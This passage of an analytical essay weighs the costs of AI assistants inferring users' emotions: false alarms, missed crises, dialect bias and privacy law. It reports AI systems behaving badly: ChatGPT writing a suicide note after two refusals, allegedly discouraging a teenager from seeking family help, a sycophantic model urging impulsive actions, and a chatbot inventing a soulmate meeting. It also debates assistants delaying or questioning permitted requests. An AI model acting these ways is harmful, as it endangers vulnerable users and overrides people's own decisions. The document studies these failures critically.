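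The Decoder reported that some users said harmless romantic language had changed ChatGPT's behaviour. If OpenAI wanted to detect distress, the system misread these users. It may have worked as intended if the aim was to detect any emotional topic, in which case the mistake was choosing such a broad target. Other users who objected were neurodivergent or under stress and had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts. The system may have correctly classified their messages as emotional, but these users disliked how it responded.

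These complaints don't show how often the system misread people. Many of the people complaining also wanted to keep GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer, and would probably have objected to any replacement. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* reported that OpenAI has since switched off GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Schools offer better evidence on false alarms because some keep records of what happened after each alert. Gaggle, a company that monitors students' school accounts, sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). Precision was therefore a little over one third. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The district's count can't measure how many students in trouble the software missed.

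In one photography class, the software flagged students' photos as nudity and automatically deleted them from their online storage. Students who had copies on their own devices could show that the flag was wrong, but anyone without a copy would have had trouble proving it because the software had deleted the evidence.

False alarms about self-harm can bring the police to someone's home. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a news report about a 17-year-old in Connecticut whose poem, written years earlier, set off an alert. Someone phoned, but her parents didn't reach the phone in time, and three officers arrived fifteen minutes later. Her parents had to wake her so that the officers could question her. The officers saw within a few minutes that it was a false alarm, but their visit had made the software's mistake more harmful,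 and her mother called it one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

The same news report describes another girl whose messages led a school counsellor to alert the police. They found she had already taken about 15 pills and rushed her to hospital. A rule requiring the school to wait until morning would have endangered this girl, although it would have spared the first one.

Police visits can also go badly when the person really is in crisis. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a ChatGPT persona and threatened OpenAI staff. His father, not software, called the police, who shot him dead during a violent episode. The case still shows that a company can't treat sending the police as a harmless precaution.

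### Missed crises

When ChatGPT users began losing touch with reality in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Allan Brooks became convinced during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers would probably have flagged his conversations, but it is unknown whether OpenAI was running them on ChatGPT at the time. If it was, the classifiers may have flagged the conversations without prompting any response, so it is unclear whether the failure was in recognition or in response.

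Sophie Rottenberg's death shows more clearly how a response can fail. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared. Rottenberg, 29, used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, and also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. She told it explicitly that she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledged them and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional and calling the 988 crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked. She died by suicide in February 2025.

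ChatGPT had recognised the suicidal thoughts, but the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought it was responding to Rottenberg's requests rather than to her state of mind. It also failed to recognise her shame or ask why she didn't want to confide in her therapist. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown other people more of her distress and might still be alive. That is plausible, but one case can't establish it. Rottenberg's therapist and family hadn't known she was suicidal, so people can also miss a crisis in someone they see regularly. The family did not sue. OpenAI told NPR it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses.

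Other accounts are allegations made in lawsuits. Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT romanticised suicide to their 16-year-old son, Adam, and discouraged him from seeking his family's help before he died in April 2025. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged many of his messages for self-harm but did not intervene, which would make this a failure to respond to his distress rather than a failure to recognise it.

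British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company flagged the attacker's conversations but didn't warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and that a single phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety team had flagged conversations about gun violence but decided that they didn't meet its threshold for a referral. Whether the team judged badly depends partly on how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, which can't be learned from the lawsuit.

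Days after British Columbia sued, a Florida case had the opposite outcome. According to an arrest report, a 30-year-old woman told Claude she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and early the next morning mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers escalated them, and she now faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she described using AI like a diary. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled the conversation. It isn't known whether she was venting or planning an attack, so the case can't count as a false alarm or a success.

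Reviewers may also be too slow to help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Flagging more messages would make this worse unless OpenAI also hired more reviewers.

An assistant can even create the impulse it should notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Such a model might have written a resignation letter for the cheerful man who forgot his residence permit, even if he had asked only whether freelancing was a good idea.

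NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how ChatGPT promised Micky Small that she would meet her soulmate at a particular place and time. She visited the place beforehand to prepare. When she couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described, it told her that the meeting would be at a nearby beach instead. Her preparation could have looked like careful thought, but she was preparing for a meeting that ChatGPT had made up.

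### Whom emotion classifiers misread

Researchers need to compare a system's error rates across groups to find out whether it misreads some more than others. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They scored 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area for features of AAVE, and annotators labelled the emotions in a sample of 875. For tweets with many AAVE features, the researchers used only labels from African American annotators fluent in AAVE, because outsiders can misinterpret its tone. For example, "You're a fool" may be friendly banter.

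SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of General American English tweets that expressed no anger, and in 60% of such tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). If an assistant used SpanEmo to delay angry requests and these error rates carried over, it would wrongly delay requests without anger more than twice as often when they were written in AAVE.

The table compares SpanEmo with two language models. A ratio of 2 means that the error was twice as common in AAVE.

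| Model | False-positive rate for anger, both dialects | Ratio for false anger | Ratio for missed joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

GPT-4o-mini made fewer false detections of anger overall, but a larger share of them were in text written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Latimer, a version of the same model further trained on more diverse texts, reduced the gap only slightly.

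Profanity seems to be one reason models misread emotion in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak AAVE depended more on profanity-related features than fluent speakers' labels did. The models also agreed more with the non-speakers than with the fluent speakers about anger, disgust and joy. A developer who tested a classifier only against non-speakers' labels could therefore miss much of the problem.

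The exact rates are uncertain. Only three annotators were fluent in AAVE, and about a quarter of the AAVE tweets had just one annotator. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets how they felt. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at least 0.05, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives in both dialects. The tweets are from 2010 to 2014 and the models are now old. Current assistants may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume this without testing them.

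No comparable study appears to give error rates for emotion inference on autistic people or people writing in a second language. On a different task, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers but few by American pupils. Someone writing in a second language may also leave out phrases that soften a request, and an assistant could misread the request as angry or urgent.

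The sociologist Damian Milton (2012) has argued that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other. A model trained on emotion labels from non-autistic people could therefore learn to misread autistic users. Checking the model against autistic users' own reports would help, but some people find it hard to identify their feelings, a trait called alexithymia. Kinnaird and colleagues (2019) estimated that it affects about half of autistic people and 5% of others.

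People can also agree that someone is angry but explain the anger differently. Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann (2008) showed participants videos of actors in job interviews. Participants gave angry men higher status than angry women. They tended to attribute a man's anger to his circumstances and a woman's to her character, for example by seeing her as an angry person or out of control. When the actor gave an outside reason for the anger, the status gap largely disappeared.

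A reader with this bias might conclude that the furious woman is resigning because of her temperament, even though her employer has underpaid her three times. Letting her explain could help, but it would be unfair for the assistant to require explanations only from women. The experiments tested people judging job applicants, so they don't show whether language models explain anger the same way. A developer could test this with requests that differ only in the writer's gender.

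### Soft paternalism and the cost of checking

Some philosophers would accept a brief check even though it will often be unnecessary. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop someone from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially involuntary, or if a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. A passer-by may hold him back if there is no time to warn him, but once he knows about the danger, he may cross.

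Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but the principle would support asking a user one question before drafting a resignation email. Asking the cheerful man "Does anything else depend on this job?" could remind him of his permit, just as a warning alerts the man at the bridge to the danger. A foolish choice can still be voluntary, so if he remembers the permit and wants to resign anyway, the assistant should write the email.

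The principle is harder to apply to the two people described at the start of this section. The manic man could answer any question fluently and at length, so a brief check might reveal nothing. An intervention is also temporary only if the person can still do what they had planned when it ends. A question would take the woman leaving her partner a minute, but if she were delayed until morning, she could lose her chance to leave.

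Critics object that repeated checks burden people who are able to decide for themselves. An average error rate doesn't show how unevenly this burden falls. If an assistant questions 10% of the requests that users have already thought through, the needless questions might be spread evenly across users, or the same tenth of users might be questioned every time. A nurse who always writes after late shifts could easily be in that tenth. Being questioned can also be insulting. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) argued that paternalism is disrespectful because it substitutes someone else's judgement for the person's own on matters that are theirs to decide.

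Another objection is that the assistant may be less reliable than the user it is checking. This is a strong argument against letting an assistant overrule users, but a weaker one against asking a question and accepting the answer. The question does more harm if the assistant then judges the answer too emotional and asks again.

Case reports may make checks on users who seem distressed or impulsive look more valuable than they are. A missed crisis can end in a death that relatives, lawyers and journalists investigate, but a needless check that delays a resignation email by eight hours rarely leads to a lawsuit. A woman leaving her partner may be unable to complain safely, and she may never learn that software judged her request impulsive. Reported cases would therefore overrepresent missed crises even if needless checks were far more common. Complaints about rerouting have a different bias,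 because users who didn't mind it had little reason to post.

A developer can still use the cases to correct assumptions about how harmful each error is. The Connecticut girl's experience shows that a false alarm that lasts only minutes can be traumatic, and Rottenberg's death shows that recommending a crisis line may not be enough. To set a decision threshold, the developer would also need to know how often each error happens and whether the check prevents any harm.

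### When users explain themselves

An assistant that asks a question has to decide how much to believe the answer. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer believes someone less because of prejudice about their group. In one of her examples, from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of killing her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

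Suppose the assistant thinks the woman leaving her partner is acting out of agitation, and she replies, "I've been planning this for months." She knows better than the assistant whether she planned this, and it has only weak signals that suggest otherwise. If it treats her denial as further evidence of agitation, nothing she writes can correct the mistake.

Testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense requires prejudice about who the speaker is, so an assistant that doubts the nurse only because it doesn't know her rota is mistaken but doesn't commit that injustice. It can also be reasonable to give someone's word less weight. People in a manic episode often don't realise they are ill, so the man's assurance that he has never thought more clearly is weak evidence if the assistant already knows about the episode. But it would be wrong to discount his word just because he had once mentioned a diagnosis.

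Developers can build prejudices into software through the labels they use for training, even if software may not hold them as people do. The findings on AAVE make this plausible, although misreading anger in a tweet is different from disbelieving what someone says about their own plans. A case report can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how the assistant would have treated someone else who gave the same explanation. A developer could test this by having people write the same request and explanation in AAVE and in General American English, and comparing how often the assistant asks again, delays or refuses.

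## Privacy costs: surveys, experiments and law

An assistant can also harm a user by inferring her emotional state correctly. The woman leaving an abusive partner had deleted her earlier conversations because he checks her phone. If the assistant infers that she is afraid and about to leave, and stores this in a note he can find, deleting the conversations won't protect her. A more accurate system wouldn't help, because an accurate note would be more useful to him than a mistaken one.

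### How an inference differs from a disclosure

When the nurse mentions that she works nights, she chooses to share that fact, but she doesn't choose to have software infer from her hours that she is probably depressed. The inference is new information about her, and she can't dispute it if she doesn't know it exists.

Inference also gives a company a reason to keep more data. To know whether 1:40 a.m. is an unusual hour for the nurse, the company needs a record of when she usually writes. It has to keep such records for everyone, because it can't tell in advance whose will matter. It may still learn little, since even predictions based on whole ChatGPT histories identified people with depressive symptoms only slightly better than guessing.

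If a company saved every flag from the earlier hypothetical system, it would store 98,000 false statements about its users along with 16,000 true ones, and it would have no easy way to tell them apart.

### One label from creation to deletion

Suppose the software labels the woman leaving her partner "afraid" based on her message. If the assistant uses the label to choose its tone and discards it within seconds, little can go wrong later. But a company may want to keep the label to help interpret later conversations, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. The label could then still be on file after the message has been deleted and she is no longer afraid.

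A company that infers users' emotional states could find other uses for those inferences, such as advertising. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would keep them away from sensitive topics such as mental health. This restriction is sensible, but a company has to classify conversations to apply it.

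Even a list of users can reveal something sensitive, such as who has looked for therapy. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the online therapy service BetterHelp of giving users' email addresses to Facebook and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep health information private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The woman's partner could see the label if he opened her account and the assistant displayed what it remembered. A court could order the company to hand it over, or hackers could steal it. If she had written from a work account, her employer might be able to see it too.

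Deleting the conversation may not delete the label, which could survive in a separate profile, a summary or a backup. A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. It concerned the messages themselves, but a court could also require a company to preserve labels.

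### What people say about emotion inference

For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 American adults who had posted about good and bad experiences in the past year. Participants imagined that a social media site had used software to infer how they felt when they posted. Most disliked the idea, and one compared it to having cameras in the house. Four were not entirely uncomfortable, some because they assumed such things already happened.

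Several participants objected more to software predicting their future feelings than to software detecting their present ones. An assistant makes such a prediction whenever it estimates whether a user will regret sending an email. Another participant minded predictions only if someone with "direct power over me" acted on them, as an assistant does when it delays a letter.

Roemmich and Andalibi (2021), in *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, asked people about software that infers someone is struggling and then intervenes. Participants were mostly negative and doubted that AI could offer real care or expertise. Any approval depended on the system being accurate, sensitive to context and helpful in the end. They interviewed 13 people, the same number as in the 2020 study and chosen by the same criteria, so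 the samples may overlap and the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Some of these participants viewed the software more favourably when they imagined it helping other people. A developer who asked the public whether assistants should slow down impulsive users could therefore overestimate how many people want this for themselves.

Larger surveys also found widespread discomfort. In a British survey by Andrew McStay, which Andalibi and Buss cite, 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition. Another 30.6% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, but only 8.2% were comfortable if the inferences were linked to them personally, as they must be for an assistant to adapt to a user's mood.

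A 2025 survey measured how comfortable nearly 600 people in the United States were with emotion inference in 11 settings, including workplaces, cars and children's toys. Comfort was low in all of them, though health care was the most acceptable, according to *Feeling unheard* (2025), an account from the University of Michigan's School of Information. People with disabilities were less comfortable than others. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except about job interviews and public spaces.

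In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 Americans about emotion inference at work, oversampling people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness. The University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) reports that 32% of respondents had seen no benefit to themselves or expected none.

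The purpose of an inference affects how people judge it. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked 300 people representative of the US population and 385 people from minority groups to judge 56 scenarios. Each scenario combined a workplace or healthcare setting, a type of data and one of 14 purposes. Participants generally viewed the inferences unfavourably, even though the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality. In the workplace scenarios, they were more positive about mental health support for whole groups than about diagnosing individuals. People from the minority groups had stronger privacy concerns but were also more positive about purposes that could improve access to care.

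These answers are about imagined systems, often ones that read faces or voices. They don't show how people would react to an assistant that asks one question before drafting a resignation letter. An inference that prompts a question may bother people less than one that appears in a manager's report.

### Whether people disclose less

Many of the people Andalibi and Buss interviewed said that if they knew a site was inferring their emotions, they would post less, write more vaguely or leave. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite behavior, based on interviews with 21 American users who had found a chatbot empathic. Almost all said they shared more when it seemed empathic, and some had disclosed grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy.

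They did this even though almost all of them thought the empathy was simulated. A few assumed that an empathic chatbot would also protect their data better, which doesn't follow. A few others avoided voice conversations because they found it easier to reveal too much when speaking. One of them said, "I think impulsivity is the main issue". Disclosures can be impulsive too, so a system that collected more emotional detail to detect impulsive requests could exploit the same impulsivity.

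The findings from the two sets of interviews may be compatible. Andalibi and Buss asked participants to imagine learning about an analysis, while Cao and colleagues' participants described conversations in which they couldn't see any analysis. People may disclose more to a chatbot that replies kindly, but less if they are told it is scoring their emotions. Cao and colleagues also chose people who had already experienced empathy from a chatbot, so their sample leaves out people whom chatbots had put off.

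Experiments on related questions suggest that beliefs about who is listening affect what people reveal. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosure and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. Both groups faced a system that appeared to be listening, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of having one's emotions analysed.

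A more direct experiment would tell some users, chosen at random, that an assistant estimates their emotions, and tell the others that it checks their spelling. Researchers could then compare how much users in each group disclosed and whether they came back. The assistant would need to estimate emotions and reply in the same way for both groups, because otherwise a difference in its tone could explain the result.

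Even a modest effect could make detection worse. Suppose 1,000 users are in distress and a detector with 80% sensitivity finds 800 of them. If a notice about the analysis leads 300 of them to write so vaguely that the detector finds only 40% of that group, it finds 680 in total. Those 300 people may also get less useful answers because they have told the assistant less. Hiding the analysis would avoid this loss, but it would also take away people's chance to object.

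### Written text under European law

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about a face or voice. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The Act classifies emotion recognition systems outside the ban as high-risk and sets transparency requirements for their use. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

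The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines treat inferring emotions from written text as outside the ban. The nurse's hospital would therefore not break this rule by providing an assistant that inferred from the words of her resignation request that she was upset.

Whether the ban applies depends more on how an assistant infers an emotion than on which emotion it infers. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban includes systems that infer emotions from keystrokes, so the hospital's assistant could break the rule by reaching the same conclusion from how the nurse typed. The ban also covers voice. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. If the nurse spoke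 to an assistant on her own account at home, the workplace ban wouldn't apply, but the assistant could still count as high-risk.

The Act's concerns about emotion recognition include limited reliability and the risk of discrimination. The weak arousal estimates in the PAIR study and the errors on African American Vernacular English show that both concerns apply to text. The article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data, and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is also unclear whether the ban covers moods. It is even less clear whether the ban covers estimates of reflectiveness, because reflectiveness is neither an emotion nor a mood.

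### When an inferred state is health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception for an assistant is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect a person's vital interests, but only if they are unable to consent, which would rarely be true of someone typing a resignation request.

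The EU Court of Justice has interpreted these sensitive categories broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. A partner's name can reveal an official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

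By the same reasoning, the label "probably depressed" is almost certainly health data when a company attaches it to a user's account, even if it isn't a diagnosis and the company inferred it from writing times and word choice. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is accurate, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

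"Angry" is different, because healthy people are often angry. One such label is probably not evidence about the nurse's health, though months of labels showing hopelessness might be. "Impulsive" is no more medical than "hasty" when it describes one request, but a company that stored it as a lasting trait, or used it to look for mania, would be much closer to recording a health condition.

It is less clear how strong an indirect link has to be. In 2024, the Court decided that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the customer will only probably take them, but it has not set a minimum probability. A single late-night conversation is weak evidence that a user has depressive symptoms, but treating every time stamp as health data on that basis would make ordinary record-keeping very difficult. It would be more workable to treat the times as health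 data only when a company uses them to estimate someone's mental health, though judges might not accept this boundary because of the Court's statement about intention in the Meta case.

A label is personal data even if it isn't health data. The nurse could ask to see it, object to it or have it corrected or erased. Correcting an inference is harder than correcting a wrong address, because the company may insist that "impulsive, 71%" accurately records what its model estimated. Adding her explanation that she had decided in March would at least put her account alongside the estimate.

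### Laws that encourage inference

China's rules on human-like AI services encourage companies to examine users' emotions. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft for public comment in December 2025, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), which would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. Five agencies issued the final measures in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*, and they took effect on 15 July.

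The news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that the final rules require platforms to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. A platform can't find distressed users without assessing other users' emotions too. The rules also require platforms to give users full control over their personal data and prevent its misuse. These duties can conflict, because a user who deletes all their data also removes the history that might show growing dependence.

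The draft rules covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people, but the final version narrowed this to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* lists workplace assistants and customer service tools among the exclusions. An assistant that only drafts letters would therefore probably be exempt, while a companion app that received the same resignation request would not.

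Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final measures use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. This could protect an adult in a manic episode, whom a rule based on age would miss. But unless users volunteered the information, platforms would have to infer it, and they would then hold a list of people they believed to be mentally ill.

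American state laws mostly require companies to respond to a narrower set of signs. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and to refer users who express them to crisis services. Neither law requires an operator to work out whether a user is acting on impulse. An operator could comply by responding to what users say outright, although the pressure to avoid missing anyone may lead it to infer more.

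Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts China's wider protection with an American approach that leaves relationships with AI to individual choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Just Security calls the American state laws fragmented and argues that federal law should treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages. A broader rule might help adults who never mention suicide but have become dependent on a chatbot. It would also mean monitoring far more ordinary conversation.

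Legal protection in the United States depends partly on where a user lives. Roemmich and Andalibi warned in 2021 that US medical privacy laws didn't cover emotions inferred from online activity, so companies could sell those inferences to insurers and advertisers. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that companies infer from other data. It generally requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing more of this information than a requested service needs.

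### Lowering the cost

Privacy researchers have mostly tried to protect the data that goes into emotion recognition. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 papers that proposed technical solutions. Of these, 39 described the input, such as faces or speech, as sensitive, but only six considered the sensitivity of the inferred emotions. A common solution was federated learning, in which devices help train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. This would keep the woman's messages out of a training database, but the finished model could still label her "afraid".

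Running the classifier on the user's own device could keep the label there too. The model would have to be small, so it would probably be less accurate than the best models. The privacy benefit is also limited when the assistant runs on a company's servers, because the company already receives the message. If the device prompts the assistant to ask whether the user wants to wait, the company can tell from the question in the conversation log that the device flagged the user.

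Discarding labels after each reply prevents later misuse but loses some accuracy, since using a person's own history modestly reduced errors in Hryhoryeva and colleagues' test. An assistant could avoid part of this loss by keeping what users chose to tell it, such as the nurse's plan from March, and discarding only its own inferences. Without stored labels, the company would find it harder to check whether its system made more mistakes about some groups than others, but it could run those checks on volunteers.

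Showing users their labels would let them correct mistakes, which could make the system more accurate. But PAIR's users rarely wrote corrections, and people who disliked a label might change their wording instead of correcting it. A visible label could also endanger the woman leaving her partner if he opens her account. An assistant could show the label once and then delete it, so she could respond without leaving a record.

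An opt-in system would respect people who don't want their emotions analysed, but it would miss most of the others it might help. If 20% of users turned it on, and impulsive requests were as common among them as among other users, a detector with 80% sensitivity would find only 16% of all impulsive requests. The cheerful man probably wouldn't think he needed this system, or pauses set in advance.

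Cao and colleagues' participants wanted automatic deletion, passwords for sensitive conversations and control over whether a chatbot could bring up old disclosures in a new context. One wanted an independent body to verify that conversations had actually been deleted. None of these measures would make an estimate less accurate while the assistant was using it, although deletion would limit what the assistant could draw on later.

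An assistant can avoid inferring a user's state by asking the same question of everyone who makes a certain kind of request. For example, it could ask everyone who wants a resignation letter whether anything else depends on their job, whatever their mood or the time of day. The answer may still be sensitive, since the cheerful man might mention his residence permit. But he would know what he had disclosed and why, and the assistant could use the answer for this letter without saving it.

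Asking everyone leads to more unnecessary questions. In the earlier example, it was still worthwhile if 20% of requests were impulsive, so in that case analysing users would reduce their privacy with no benefit.

At a base rate of 2%, it was better to ask only flagged users. The net benefit was 222,000 units over a million requests, or about 0.22 per request, where one unit is the harm done by an unnecessary question. To get this benefit, the system has to analyse every request, including those it never flags. On these invented figures, the analysis would therefore be worthwhile only if it harmed the average user less than about a fifth as much as an unnecessary question.
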